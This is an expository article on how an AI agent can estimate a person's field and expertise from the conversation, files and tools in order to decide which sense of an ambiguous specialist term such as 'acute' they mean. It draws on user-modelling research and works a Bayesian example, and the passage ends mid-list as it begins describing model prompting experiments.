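# How an AI agent infers a person's expertise to decide what a specialist term means

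## Why the meaning of a specialist term can depend on who uses it

Many professions give ordinary words their own meanings, as medicine does with "acute" and electronics does with "bias". The words look the same in either sense, so a listener has to work out which meaning the speaker intends, partly from what they know about the speaker. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, has the same problem whenever an instruction contains such a word. Often it knows nothing about the speaker except what the conversation shows.

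Suppose an agent manages a list of patients, and someone types "Put the acute cases at the top." In medicine, "acute" describes a condition that began suddenly or recently, but in everyday speech it often means severe. One patient on the list has had a mild itch since yesterday, and another has crippling back pain that began nine years ago. The patient with the itch belongs at the top if "acute" has its medical meaning, but the patient with back pain does if it has its everyday meaning. The agent could follow either reading, and the wording gives no reason to prefer one.

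An agent's *principal* is the person whose instructions it acts on. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, also counts Anthropic and the businesses that build products on Claude as principals. Documents and search results are not principals. If the principal pastes in a referral letter, the vocabulary in it is that of the letter's writer. A *specialist term* is a word or phrase with a fixed sense within a field. Its *field sense* is what the field's practitioners mean by it, and its *everyday sense* is what it means in ordinary speech.

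### How far apart the two senses of "acute" are

Brieflands' *Correct and Preferred Usage of Acute, Chronic in Articles*, a medical publisher's note for its authors, states that "acute" and "chronic" refer to duration, not severity. It gives "acute, mild pruritus" (itching) as an example of correct usage. That phrase would seem contradictory to someone who takes "acute" to mean severe.

Barker, Reid and Minns Lowe (2009), in *Divided by a lack of common language?*, discussed the word "acute" with focus groups in the English West Midlands. There was one group each of chiropractors, family doctors, osteopaths and physiotherapists, and five groups of lay people, some of whom had been treated for back pain. The clinicians took "acute" to mean recent onset. Lay people usually understood it as severe, sharp or confined to one spot. A minority of those with back pain gave the clinicians' sense,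 and some lay people thought that acute pain was milder than chronic pain. The study had too few groups to show what share of the public holds each view, but it suggests that "the everyday sense" is only the most common of several.

Medical sources also don't separate the two senses of "acute" as consistently as the editors would like. HSE's *Explaining medical words*, a guide from Ireland's public health service, suggests replacing "acute" with "sudden and severe", which merges the two senses. *MedlinePlus*, an American health site for the public, defines the word in much the same way, and *Clinical pathway modelling*, a review of research on hospital care, uses that definition to sort its papers. Both definitions come from material for lay readers, so they may reflect lay usage more than clinical usage. Still, learning that the principal is a doctor should make the field sense of "acute"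 only more probable, not certain.

### Familiar words with a second meaning

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two forms of jargon. Specialists may coin a word, such as "hydromyelia", or reuse an existing one, such as "tears" for ruptures in a muscle. Outsiders can miss the specialist meaning of a reused word because they already know another meaning for it, whereas a coined word looks unfamiliar.

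*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) suggests that language models have the same weakness. The study used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and asked models multiple-choice questions that depended on those vocabularies without showing the definitions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 4.2% of the questions wrong when a word had its usual meaning, 12.7% when the word was a new coinage, and 36.5% when a common word had a new meaning. On a separate set of questions that stated the new meaning, it followed that meaning 99.8% of the time. The model can therefore apply an unusual meaning when given one, but a familiar word doesn't signal that an unusual meaning is intended. These percentages don't transfer to "acute", because the study's definitions belonged to documents rather than people, a model drafted the answer key, and any large model has been trained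 on both senses of "acute". The study also doesn't show which of those senses a model would treat as the usual one.

Reuse of this kind is common across the sciences. Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, measured it in 12 million English abstracts from 293 subfields. For each of some 4,400 widespread words they sampled a thousand occurrences and had a language model propose five substitutes for the word in each. Substitutes that tend to turn up together mark out a sense: a program that proposes fish names for one "bass" will rarely propose musical terms for the same one. They then scored how closely each sense belongs to each field:

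$$S_f(t_i) = \frac{\log\big(P(t_i \mid f)\,/\,P(t_i)\big)}{-\log P(t_i, f)}$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th sense of the word $t$. $P(t_i \mid f)$ is the probability of that sense in the abstracts of field $f$, $P(t_i)$ is its probability across all the abstracts and a large sample of Wikipedia, and $P(t_i, f)$ is the joint probability of sense and field. A score of 1 means the sense and field always occur together, and 0 means they are independent. "Root" scores 0.413 in dentistry, where its substitutes include "crown" and "tooth", and 0.330 in horticulture, where they include "plant" and "branch". "Bias" has a distinct sense in each of statistics, optoelectronics, cognitive psychology and climatology, and each sense scores above 0.2 in its field.

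The ratio inside the logarithm compares how often a sense occurs among one field's writers with how often it occurs overall. When the ratio is far from 1, knowing the writer's field helps an agent infer the meaning. The measurements cover abstracts, which researchers write mostly for colleagues, and the same researchers may well use terms more loosely when they type to an assistant.

A narrow system can often work out what a term means from the task alone, without considering the speaker. Kilgarriff, in *What is word sense disambiguation good for?*, argued in the 1990s that word senses exist only relative to some purpose, and that a system with a model of its own small domain can usually check whether the whole request makes sense within that model. If it does, the word almost certainly has its domain sense. This check fails for the patient list because the list records both a date of onset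 and a severity score, so "acute" makes sense whether it refers to onset or severity. The agent then has to rely on what it can learn about the person.

Human listeners seem to handle this ambiguity by keeping several possible meanings in mind. In *Shades of confusion*, Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) give the example of "trial", which means a stimulus presentation to a cognitive psychologist, a clinical study to a doctor and a court appearance to a lawyer. They describe the listener's knowledge as a probability distribution over the meanings a given partner may be using, rather than a fixed dictionary. To test whether people have such distributions, they asked 485 participants to match words to colours and predict whether others would make the same choices, which the participants did fairly accurately. Matching words to colours is quite different from interpreting technical vocabulary,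 but the result fits the idea that people know roughly which of their own associations a stranger is likely to share.

### Three questions inside "expertise"

A speaker's expertise can affect what they mean by a specialist term, but "expertise" combines three separate questions: which field's vocabulary the person uses, how well they command it, and whether they mean a particular term as that field does.

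An agent needs to know a person's field as well as their level of expertise, because an expert in one field may not know how another uses a term. In *A chronic problem with language*, Salisbury, a GP in Oxford, recalls asking her non-medical friends what "acute" and "chronic" meant. They thought both words meant severe, and so did a friend who is a professor in another science. This is an anecdote from a newspaper-style column, but it shows how an agent could misread the professor if it assumed that a highly educated person would use the medical senses. Two professions can also each have a fixed sense of the same word. In Germany, "acute" is a legal term in the rules on health care for asylum seekers, where it helps determine whether treatment must wait for paperwork. *Translating restrictive law into practice*, an ethnographic study of that system, found that administrators and clinicians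 each knew the other group might define the word differently and allowed for this when they communicated. An expert in a benefits office who gives an agent instructions might therefore use "acute" in its legal sense, rather than to mean recent onset or severe pain.

People know a specialist vocabulary to different degrees, and most attempts to measure expertise try to measure this knowledge. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to classify people as novices, intermediates or experts on the topic of a conversation. It defines an intermediate as someone who may have learned some of the terms but not how to apply them in different situations. Such a person could easily write "acute" after seeing it in a hospital letter. Barker and colleagues found that people who were familiar with a term did not necessarily understand it.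 Lay people who had been treated for back pain did better on a few very specific terms, but otherwise had much the same misconceptions as people who had never had it.

Knowing a term's specialist sense does not settle which sense a person means on a given occasion. The clinicians in the focus groups knew both senses of "acute", wrote the word in their notes and avoided it with patients. A physiotherapist who passes on a patient's complaint might well repeat the patient's word with the patient's meaning. *Sublanguage Terms*, a study of specialist vocabularies in research abstracts, found that even when a word appears in a field's dictionary, authors in that field may not use it in the dictionary's sense. People without training in a field can also understand a term in its specialist sense, as did the minority of back pain sufferers who took "acute" to mean recent.

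### From the conversation to the list

An agent that takes the speaker into account starts with signals, meaning anything in the conversation that one kind of speaker is more likely to produce than another, such as an abbreviation that only ward staff use. It uses these signals to form an *expertise estimate*, its probabilities for which field the principal belongs to and how well they know it. It combines the estimate with the sentence and the task to choose a sense of the term, then acts on that sense, for example by sorting patients by date of onset or by severity. The principal may then correct it. If the agent sorted by onset and the principal objects that the sickest people should come first, the agent can fix both the list and its estimate.

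Nobody can count on that correction. A principal who wanted the list ranked by severity will probably notice an itch above crippling pain. Someone who skims only the first screen of two hundred names may not, and the list will look orderly whether or not it uses the ranking they wanted.

The expertise estimate is one part of a *user model*, which is everything a system represents about the person it is talking to. In *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* (1988), Kass and Finin initially defined it as "the knowledge about the user, either explicitly or implicitly encoded," that a system uses to improve the interaction. They objected that this definition was too broad, because even a FORTRAN compiler would have a user model in its designers' assumptions about programmers. They sorted the contents of a user model into goals and plans, capabilities, attitudes, and knowledge or belief.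 Expertise falls mostly under the last of these, but the others can also settle what someone means. In an example they take from earlier work, a traveller at a station information booth asks "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" and the attendant answers "Gate 10". The attendant has guessed that the traveller wants to board or meet the train, and doesn't need to estimate how much the traveller knows about railways.

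### Interpreting a request and pitching an answer

A system can use the same estimate of a person's expertise to work out what their words mean or to decide how to word a reply. Kass and Finin separated these uses in their chart of uses for a user model, listing the resolution of ambiguity under interpretation and the choice of words under providing information. The systems they described that sorted users by expertise did so to tailor their replies. One adjusted the amount of explanation to the user's level. Another, TAILOR, explained to novices how a thing works and gave experts a breakdown of its parts.

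Most research on estimating expertise still aims to tailor the response to the person. *ExPerT* (2026) presents a system that predicts a person's level from the text of a query and how they type it, then restructures the explanation to suit. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) uses follow-up questions to find out what a person understands, for the same purpose.

An agent needs more information to interpret a specialist term than to choose how much to explain. To explain kidney disease at the right level, it may only need to place the reader somewhere between novice and expert. To interpret "acute", it also needs to know the person's field and which sense people in that field and at that level tend to have in mind. Knowing that someone is "intermediate in medicine" helps the agent choose how much to explain, but isn't enough to determine which sense of "acute" they mean, and therefore which column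 to sort by.

Someone who gets an answer that is too simple or too difficult can usually tell and ask for another. But if the agent misreads an instruction, the person gets competent work on the wrong task, and the mistake may be harder to notice. A writer who is unsure of the reader can also avoid the specialist term. The NHS style guide, which covers public information from Britain's health service, recommends "sudden" or "short-term" instead of "acute". The agent with the patient list can do the same in its own messages, but the principal has already typed "acute", so the agent has to interpret the word or ask what it means.

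Results on pitching explanations to a person's level of expertise are therefore only indirect evidence about interpretation. If a model can tell novices from experts by their messages, that is evidence that it can estimate expertise reasonably well, which an agent needs to do for both tasks. Testing whether the same model would put the right patient at the top of the list requires a different experiment that scores which sense of the term it chose.

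## What in a conversation shows expertise, and how an estimate is updated

Hospital staff often write "pt c/o SOB" for a patient who complains of shortness of breath, so seeing those letters in a message makes it more probable that a clinician typed it. How much more probable depends on how often clinicians write that way compared with other people. This comparison is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. If clinicians use an abbreviation in 30 of every 100 conversations and other people use it in 1 of every 100, its likelihood ratio in favour of "clinician" is 30. A word that both groups type equally often has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate, however technical it looks.

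When a message reads as if an expert wrote it, an agent also has to consider who else might have written it, which is easy to forget. Medical secretaries, students and patients with a folder of hospital letters all write some of the things that doctors write. The same applies when the evidence is what the person says about their job, how they reacted earlier in the conversation, or the files and tools around the task.

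### Vocabulary

Counts of specialist terms give a rough idea of how much vocabulary reveals about expertise. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* compared 1,198 queries to an assistant for a customer-data platform, 417 from expert users and 781 from intermediate ones. The platform has an official dictionary of its terminology, so the researchers could count the terms by machine. Experts' queries contained an average of 0.194 dictionary terms, and intermediates' queries 0.104. If few queries contain more than one term, these averages are close to the share of queries that contain any. A term then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in favour of "expert" over "intermediate". A query with no term has a ratio of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence.

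Those figures compare two groups who both know the product. The researchers had no labelled queries from novices and assumed that novices use even less jargon. A rare clinical abbreviation, which few outsiders have seen, could well have a much higher ratio than 1.9. The absence of a specialist term is probably weak evidence in other settings too, because most of what experts type is ordinary language. For example, a surgeon typing to an assistant between operations may well write "bad knees first".

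*Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior* (White, Dumais and Teevan, 2009) uses search logs to compare experts and non-experts in medicine, finance, law and computer science. In their own field, experts wrote longer and more technical queries, visited different websites and found what they wanted more often. The researchers also built a model that predicted expertise from search behaviour. Because the logs didn't include job titles, they classed people as experts based on the specialist sites they visited, a method that will also label some patients who research their condition as medical experts.

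People can also pick up terms without the knowledge behind them, whether from a hospital letter or from the agent's own messages. A term is stronger evidence of expertise when the person uses it before the agent or any document in the conversation does. How they use it is also evidence. A doctor using "acute" to mean recent onset would not write "My acute back pain is now in its ninth year."

What a person chooses to specify can show knowledge even when the words are plain. In *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2026), people looked for products such as digital cameras by talking to a recommender system. Novices tended to describe goals and situations, while experts tended to name technical constraints and components. Similarly, someone without clinical training might ask the agent with the patient list for "the people who can't wait", while a physiotherapist might ask for "onset within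 six weeks". This signal is harder to copy than a single word, but it can still mislead, because an expert who wants to delegate the details may state only the goal, as a novice would.

### Stated profession

When a person mentions their job, the agent can guess a great deal that they haven't mentioned. Herbert Clark (1996), in the chapter "Common ground" of *Using Language*, imagines learning that Ann is an ophthalmologist. He would assume that she knows all about eyes, including their anatomy, diseases and treatment, although he knows few of the particulars himself. Clark calls those particulars *inside information*, which members of a community mutually assume that other members have. Outsiders have only *outside information*, an idea of the kinds of things that insiders know.

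A language model has read much of the inside information of many professions without belonging to any of them. If it learns that Ann is an ophthalmologist, it can list particular terms she probably knows, which Clark could not do. But the list describes ophthalmologists in general. Ann may have retired twenty years ago, or have specialised so narrowly that half the list is unfamiliar to her.

*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* used profession in much the same way. For a user study of the customer-data assistant, its authors consulted experts on the platform and mapped each job role to the level of expertise an average person in that role would have in each area of the product. They wanted separate levels because one user can easily be an expert in one area and a novice in another. The mapping spares people a long questionnaire, but it assigns the same average levels to everyone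 with the same job title.

It is harder to infer what people mean by a specialist term when their profession is close to the field but outside it, because the vocabulary people learn in a job doesn't always follow from where they work. A hospital finance manager works among clinicians and may type "acute" every day. But in hospital administration the word often describes a type of service, as in "acute beds", which are for short-term treatment rather than long-term care. The manager's "acute cases" might be everyone in those beds, whatever the date of onset or the severity. A vet may never have treated a human patient, yet uses "acute" much as a physician does.

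The form of the statement also matters. "I'm the registrar on call" is better evidence than "I work in healthcare", and "my sister is a nurse" is better evidence of the sister's expertise than of the speaker's. Some people also claim a profession in the hope of a fuller answer. According to Clark, people grade this sort of evidence all the time, treating some common ground as nearly certain and some as unlikely, and they know that their judgements can be wrong. He includes nationality and religion among the categories people use in this way, but inferring expertise from them carries its own risks.

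### Earlier messages and reactions to jargon

Isaacs and Clark (1987), in *References in Conversations Between Experts and Novices*, asked pairs of people, some of whom knew New York and some of whom did not, to arrange pictures of the city's landmarks by talking about them. Partners worked out each other's level of expertise almost immediately and adjusted the names and descriptions they used. For example, someone who knows New York can say "the Chrysler Building" and, if the partner hesitates, switch to "the tower with a pointed top". During the task, experts supplied names and novices learned them.

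This detection is easier with landmarks than with words like "acute". A person who has never heard of the Chrysler Building can't find its picture from the name alone, so the gap in their knowledge is immediately clear. Everybody recognises "acute", so two people can use it in different senses for a whole conversation without either hesitating. Reactions are therefore much more informative for coined terms and names than for familiar words with a second meaning. An agent can still use a person's reaction to an unfamiliar clinical term as indirect evidence of how they would use "acute".

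Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, explain where such reactions come from. When Alan says "my dogs" to mean his feet, he and Barbara have to reach a shared belief about what he means. Barbara gives him evidence that she is attending and understanding, and they update their common ground as they talk. Clark and Brennan call this process *grounding*. An agent that types its messages gets this evidence from replies rather than nods or puzzled looks. Suppose it asks whether to include patients with comorbidities (other conditions a patient has at the same time). "Only the diabetics" shows that the principal understood the word, while "what are those?" shows that they didn't. "Yes" shows very little, because people often agree to things they haven't fully understood.

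Some dialogue systems have used people's behaviour as well as their words as evidence of expertise. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* lists several examples. AthosMail, a speech-based email system from 2004, counted timeouts, help requests and interruptions to adapt to its users. A bus information system from 2003 used acoustic cues to sort callers by skill and knowledge, and *ExPerT* uses how a person types. A system can collect these measurements from every message without asking the user anything, but each has causes other than ignorance. A long pause may mean that the person is confused or that a colleague has interrupted them.

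An agent that has explained a term also has to allow for what the person has learned since. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) followed partners who referred to the same figures repeatedly. One pair took 54 words and six turns to settle on a figure the first time, 11 words by the third round, and four by the sixth. They report that many other studies found the same gain in efficiency, including the one with the New York landmarks. A short, confident label late in a conversation may therefore be one the partners worked out together. If the agent explained "acute" ten minutes ago and the person now uses it correctly, the agent has good evidence that the person understands that word but hardly any about their training.

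The role of expert can also pass back and forth within a single conversation. Jacoby and Gonzales, who studied the group meetings of a university physics team, argue that simply dividing people into experts and novices overlooks how these roles shift as people talk. A ward manager might correct the agent about which patients belong to which consultant, then ask it how to sort a spreadsheet by two columns. Her question should lower the agent's estimate of her spreadsheet skill but not of her clinical knowledge.

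To learn from reactions, an agent has to say something that people with different knowledge would react to differently. Kostric and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a recommender needs to know a user's level before it can tailor its questions but may need tailored questions to find out the level. People left to talk freely also keep to the features they already know, so their gaps don't show. An agent that avoids every specialist term to be considerate also never sees how the principal handles one.

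### Files, tools and the task

The material around a message can point to a field before the principal has typed anything. The subject of a question can also point to one. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, a classifier assigns each query to an area of the product, and the assistant then looks up the user's expertise in that area. The classifier chose an acceptable area 82.2% of the time in a test against approximate labels, which the researchers took from the documents the system retrieved for each query. The subject of a question shows which part of a person's knowledge is relevant, but not how much they know about it, since novices and experts ask about the same subjects.

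Files, like pasted letters, reflect the expertise of whoever wrote them. A column headed "date of onset" suggests that whoever designed the patient list thinks in clinical terms. The principal who wants the list sorted may be that person, or a receptionist who opened it from a shared drive. A file is better evidence about the principal if the conversation shows that they wrote it, for example if they explain why they arranged the columns that way.

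Access to a tool is stronger evidence of expertise the more tightly the organisation restricts it. If a hospital lets only qualified prescribers use its prescribing system, a principal who can use it is probably a prescriber. Access to the appointment calendar is weak evidence, because nearly everyone in the building may have it. Shared logins weaken both inferences. On a busy ward, a nurse may leave a session open, and the next instruction may come from somebody else.

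### How earlier systems updated their estimates

Researchers have been turning signals of this kind into estimates since the 1970s. Elaine Rich described one of the first methods in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979). Her program, Grundy, recommended novels. In early user modelling a *stereotype* was a neutral technical name for a default profile, and Grundy worked from a collection of them:

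1. Grundy asked new users to describe themselves in a few words.
2. Some of those words triggered stereotypes, and one user could trigger several.
3. Each stereotype supplied values for a number of traits, with a rating for how confident Grundy should be in each value.
4. Grundy merged the values into a model of the individual. Stereotypes that agreed about a trait strengthened the rating, and stereotypes that conflicted weakened it.
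5. It recommended a book. If the user didn't like the suggestion, Grundy asked why and revised the traits behind it.

If the patient-list agent followed Rich's plan, it would make dozens of assumptions as soon as it read the word "nurse", including one about "acute". It would have a useful estimate after a single message, but a wrong trigger would bring in dozens of wrong assumptions, which the agent would then have to find and correct one by one.

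David Chin's KNOME, from the 1980s, estimated a user's expertise from particular things the user did or didn't know. It was the user-modelling part of the UNIX Consultant, a program at Berkeley that answered questions about the UNIX operating system. Chin sorted users into novices, beginners, intermediates and experts, and sorted commands and other facts about UNIX into simple, mundane and complex ones, plus an esoteric group that even experts might not know. Rules connected the two scales. For example, intermediates and experts know all the simple commands, while novices know only some of them and none of the complex ones.

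KNOME could apply those rules in both directions. A user who asked how to delete a file evidently didn't know a simple command, which ruled out "intermediate" and "expert". A user who mentioned a complex command in passing couldn't be a novice. Once KNOME had estimated the user's level, it used that to predict whether they knew commands not yet mentioned. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* attributes a similar method to Robert Wilensky, who led the Berkeley project, and describes it as an assumed mapping between knowledge and expertise.

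The approach depends on everyone learning things in roughly the same order, which is more plausible for the commands of one operating system than for the vocabulary of medicine. A dermatologist may know skin terms that few other doctors have met but have forgotten some basic terms from obstetrics. Such a person would be hard to classify with KNOME's rules, because the evidence would point to both "expert" and "beginner".

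Desmarais, Maluf and Liu (1995), in *User-Expertise Modeling with Empirically Derived Probabilistic Implication Networks*, estimated the probability that a user knows each item instead of assigning the user a level. They tested a group of people on many small pieces of knowledge about a text editor and looked for pairs of items that people tended to know together. The network includes the implication $A \rightarrow B$ if almost everyone who knows item $A$ also knows item $B$, and almost everyone who doesn't know $B$ doesn't know $A$ either. When a new user shows that they know $A$, the program raises the probability that they know $B$. When a user turns out not to know $B$, it lowers the probability that they know $A$. Each change can pass along further links, so a few observations can update the estimates for many items.

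An implication network for medical vocabulary might include a link from "idiopathic", which describes a disease of unknown cause, to the clinical sense of "acute". The link would come from data about which terms people know together, whereas Chin had to rely on his own judgement of how difficult each command was. It would also help the agent estimate whether the person knows the specific term it has to interpret, which a general rating such as "intermediate in medicine" does not. But someone has to test a suitable group of people first, and the links may not hold for a different group. Nurses and medical coders, for instance, may learn the same terms in a different order.

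The system in Janarthanam and Lemon's *Adaptive Generation in Dialogue Systems Using Dynamic User Modeling* (2014) talked people through setting up a home broadband connection, and updated its estimate of what each person knew from their reactions. For each piece of equipment, it could use a technical name, such as "broadband filter", or describe how the thing looked. It recorded that the user didn't know a name if they asked what it meant, and that they did know it if they carried on without asking. It then used this record to choose the wording of its next instruction. Instead of writing the rule for that choice by hand, Janarthanam and Lemon trained the system on simulated users with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and comes to favour those that earn a higher score.

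*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* reports that adapting to users' knowledge of jargon in this way improved their success at the task. Using a technical name also gave the system a way around the chicken-and-egg problem, because each use tested whether the user knew the name. The test works for "broadband filter" because users have to pick up the right object, so those who don't know the name have a reason to ask. If the agent with the patient list wrote "I've put the acute cases first", a principal who takes "acute" to mean severe would have no reason to ask, and the system's rule would record that they know the term.

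### A 2025 prompt that judges expertise from style

Current systems often leave the estimate of expertise entirely to a language model. In *Towards Conversational Development Environments*, Gallaba, Arabat and colleagues (2025) built AlignMind, a group of language-model agents that question people about software they want and turn the answers into written requirements. After each message, one agent receives the whole dialogue again and rates the user's expertise as "Novice", "Intermediate" or "Expert". Its prompt contains five yes-or-no questions about whether the user's messages express goodwill, refer to prior expertise, organise information, use metaphors and show fluency of speech. The prompt also includes counts of words, long words and negations, and an instruction to reason from all of this to a level.

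The prompt justifies its cues by citing research, including a finding that messages with fewer anxiety-related words and more negations "were perceived as more expert". That research concerns what makes a writer *seem* expert to readers, and experts don't necessarily write that way. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* cites earlier work that links longer words to perceived expertise, but the experts in its own data seem to have used shorter words than the intermediates. Experts' queries scored 86.0 on Flesch Reading Ease and intermediates' scored 79.3, where a higher score means easier text. Longer sentences and words with more syllables both lower the score, and the experts wrote longer sentences, so their words must have had fewer syllables. Counting long words on that platform would therefore have favoured the less expert group.

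Negations are no more reliable as a sign of expertise. "I don't know why it isn't working and I can't find the button" contains three, but it doesn't sound like an expert. Goodwill and fluency probably reflect a person's manners and first language more than their medical training. Of the eight cues, only a reference to prior expertise bears directly on what a person knows.

"Put the acute cases at the top" has seven words, no negation, no metaphor and no reference to experience. None of the prompt's questions is about specialist vocabulary, so the prompt doesn't direct the model to "acute", the one word that might matter. The model may notice it anyway, because it reads the dialogue itself, but it still has to answer with a level of expertise that isn't tied to a field. That may be enough for AlignMind, which uses the level to avoid overwhelming people with jargon. In the paper's running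 example, the agent returns "Novice" for a user who asks for an app that gives detailed weather forecasts for specific regions, though a professional programmer could have typed the same request.

The older systems had explicit rules for how each observation changed the estimate. If KNOME misjudged someone's expertise, Chin could trace the mistake to a particular command and change its difficulty rating. AlignMind's designers can read the reasoning that the model writes out, but they can't be sure it shows how much each cue actually affected the estimate. But a model can respond to signals that no designer thought to list, and it can revise its first estimate because it rereads the dialogue every time.

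However, AlignMind's single label leaves out information that an interpreter would need. The label "expert" doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain or only slightly inclined towards it, or whether the model treated five cues as separate pieces of evidence or as results of one cause. Gallaba and colleagues tested AlignMind with language models that played users with assigned expertise levels, and they scored the finished requirements and workflows. Those scores don't show how often the expertise agent chose the right level.

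### Combining signals with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how far each piece of evidence should move an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let $C$ mean that the principal is a clinician and let $e$ be a piece of evidence:

$$\frac{P(C \mid e)}{P(\text{not } C \mid e)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(e \mid C)}{P(e \mid \text{not } C)}$$

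The left side is the odds after the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the evidence, and the second is the likelihood ratio.

In this invented example, one in five of the people who give instructions to the patient-list agent are clinicians. The starting probability that the principal is a clinician is therefore 0.2, and the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The principal then uses clinical vocabulary unprompted, which clinicians do six times as often as other users, so the odds become 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the new probability, 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6.

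Next the principal mentions working on a ward, which clinicians do four times as often as other users. Multiplying again gives odds of 1.5 × 4 = 6 and a probability of 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86. This step is correct only if the two signals are independent within each group, meaning that clinicians who use clinical vocabulary are no more likely than other clinicians to mention a ward, and the same is true among non-clinicians. That is unlikely in a hospital, because the non-clinicians who use clinical vocabulary are largely people such as ward clerks and medical secretaries, who also have reason to mention a ward.

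Counting people shows the effect. Imagine 1,000 principals whose habits fit the same likelihood ratios:

| | Clinicians | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All principals | 200 | 800 |
| Use clinical vocabulary unprompted | 120 | 80 |
| Mention ward work | 80 | 80 |
| Do both | 72 | 32 |

Among the clinicians, 60% use clinical vocabulary, compared with 10% of the others, a ratio of 6. Similarly, 40% of the clinicians and 10% of the others mention ward work, a ratio of 4. Among people who use clinical vocabulary, however, 72 of the 120 clinicians (60%) and 32 of the 80 others (40%) mention a ward, so that mention multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The odds are then 0.25 × 6 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of about 0.69. The bottom row gives the same answer directly, since 72 of the 104 people who do both are clinicians.

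An agent that multiplied the ratios as if they were independent would believe it had a one in seven chance of being wrong about the principal. The real chance is nearly one in three. Neither signal is redundant in itself. If the ward came up first, it would have its full ratio of 4, and the vocabulary would then add 2.25 instead of 6, for the same total. The general rule for two pieces of evidence is to multiply the ratio for one by the ratio that the other has once the first is known:

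$$\frac{P(e_1, e_2 \mid C)}{P(e_1, e_2 \mid \text{not } C)} = \frac{P(e_1 \mid C)}{P(e_1 \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(e_2 \mid e_1, C)}{P(e_2 \mid e_1, \text{not } C)}$$

Signals in a conversation are often correlated because they share a cause, such as the person's job, which affects their vocabulary, the tools they can open and the documents they have to hand. An agent can also double-count evidence that the starting probability already includes. If the figure of one in five already describes the people who use this patient list, the agent shouldn't treat the principal's use of the list as further evidence.

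An agent can reduce the problem by considering more kinds of people. If it only distinguishes clinicians from everyone else, it groups a ward clerk with a visitor who has never worked in a hospital. Treating ward clerks as a separate group removes much of the link between clinical vocabulary and ward work, because being a ward clerk explains both. Mentioning a ward then does little to separate clerks from clinicians, so the agent should look for something clerks don't do, such as giving a diagnosis of their own.

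Repetition is the easiest form of double counting to miss. Suppose the principal uses clinical vocabulary in three messages, and each time the agent multiplies the odds that the principal is a clinician by 6. The odds rise to 54 and the probability to 0.98, although a medical secretary would use the same vocabulary in all three messages. The principal then asks what "idiopathic" means, which we can suppose a clinician is only a tenth as likely as anyone else to ask. An agent that had counted the vocabulary once would lower its probability from 0.6 to 0.13, but one that had counted it three times would lower it only to 0.84.

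## How accurately language models estimate expertise

To measure how often a model judges expertise correctly, researchers need to know how expert each person is. They can't observe expertise directly, so they estimate it by giving people a knowledge test, asking them to rate themselves, or having an annotator read the conversation and decide. The choice of method matters because these methods often give different results for who is an expert.

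A ward clerk who has typed discharge letters for twenty years may rate her knowledge of medical terms highly and still get many definitions wrong in a written test. An annotator who saw only her messages, full of clinical abbreviations, might take her for a nurse. A model that called her an expert would match her own rating and the annotator's judgment, but not her test result. When she types "Put the acute cases at the top", the agent needs to know only what she means by "acute". Of the three measures, a test that included the word would come closest to showing that.

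### Against a knowledge test

Kostric and colleagues tested participants' product knowledge for RecQuest, their collection of conversations with a recommender system. They recruited people online and assigned each person one product: bicycles, laptops, digital cameras, running shoes or smartwatches. Participants first rated themselves as novices, intermediates or experts. They then marked 30 statements about the product as definitely true, probably true, probably false or definitely false, or said they didn't know. ChatGPT wrote the statements, and human experts checked them.

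Each participant read a short story about someone who needed a camera, such as a volunteer who has to photograph distant birds from uneven trails, with no mention of technical features. The participant then had up to 15 minutes to find the one camera that met that person's needs by talking to the recommender, with a £1 bonus for the right choice. This made people who knew little about cameras talk about them anyway. The researchers collected 515 dialogues, each with about ten messages from the participant. They labelled participants with test scores in the bottom fifth "novice", those in the top fifth "expert" and the rest "intermediate".

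Self-ratings matched the test scores only weakly, and many people who had called themselves intermediate or expert did badly on the test. The researchers checked which measure better predicted success in the game to decide which to trust. When people were grouped by test score, 40.4% of experts and 35.9% of novices found the right product. Novices did better than experts when the groups were based on self-ratings, at 44.4% against 36.4%. The researchers took this as strong evidence that overconfidence had distorted the self-ratings.

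The weak match between self-ratings and scores is a good reason to distrust the ratings, but the success rates in the game add little further evidence. A fifth of 515 is 103 people, and chance alone would often produce a gap of 4.5 points between groups of that size. The eight-point reversal isn't much stronger evidence. Success also depended heavily on the product, from 29.1% for cameras to 67.9% for bicycles, so a few extra bicycle games in one group could shift its average.

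Experts and novices talked differently. Novices' typical words included "good", "recommend" and "comfort", while experts' included "brake", "autofocus" and "performance". Experts mentioned more technical attributes per conversation, such as disc brakes, than novices did (9.01 against 6.80). But they also described more intended uses, such as riding to work (5.38 against 4.59), so technical attributes made up a similar share of what each group specified (62.6% for experts and 59.8% for novices).

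Experts seem to have mentioned more technical attributes than novices mostly because they wrote more. Experts sent an average of 10.68 messages of 17.3 words, or about 185 words, while novices sent 9.87 messages of 14.0 words, or about 138. That works out to about 4.9 technical attributes per hundred words for both groups. Multiplying averages is only approximate, but the result suggests that a count of technical terms in a long conversation partly measures how much the person wrote. An agent given a seven-word instruction about acute cases can't even use length as evidence of expertise.

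#### Fourteen attempts at the labels

The researchers next gave the transcripts to language models and asked for one of the three levels. They tried three kinds of prompt:

- The holistic prompt asked for a single judgement of the whole conversation.
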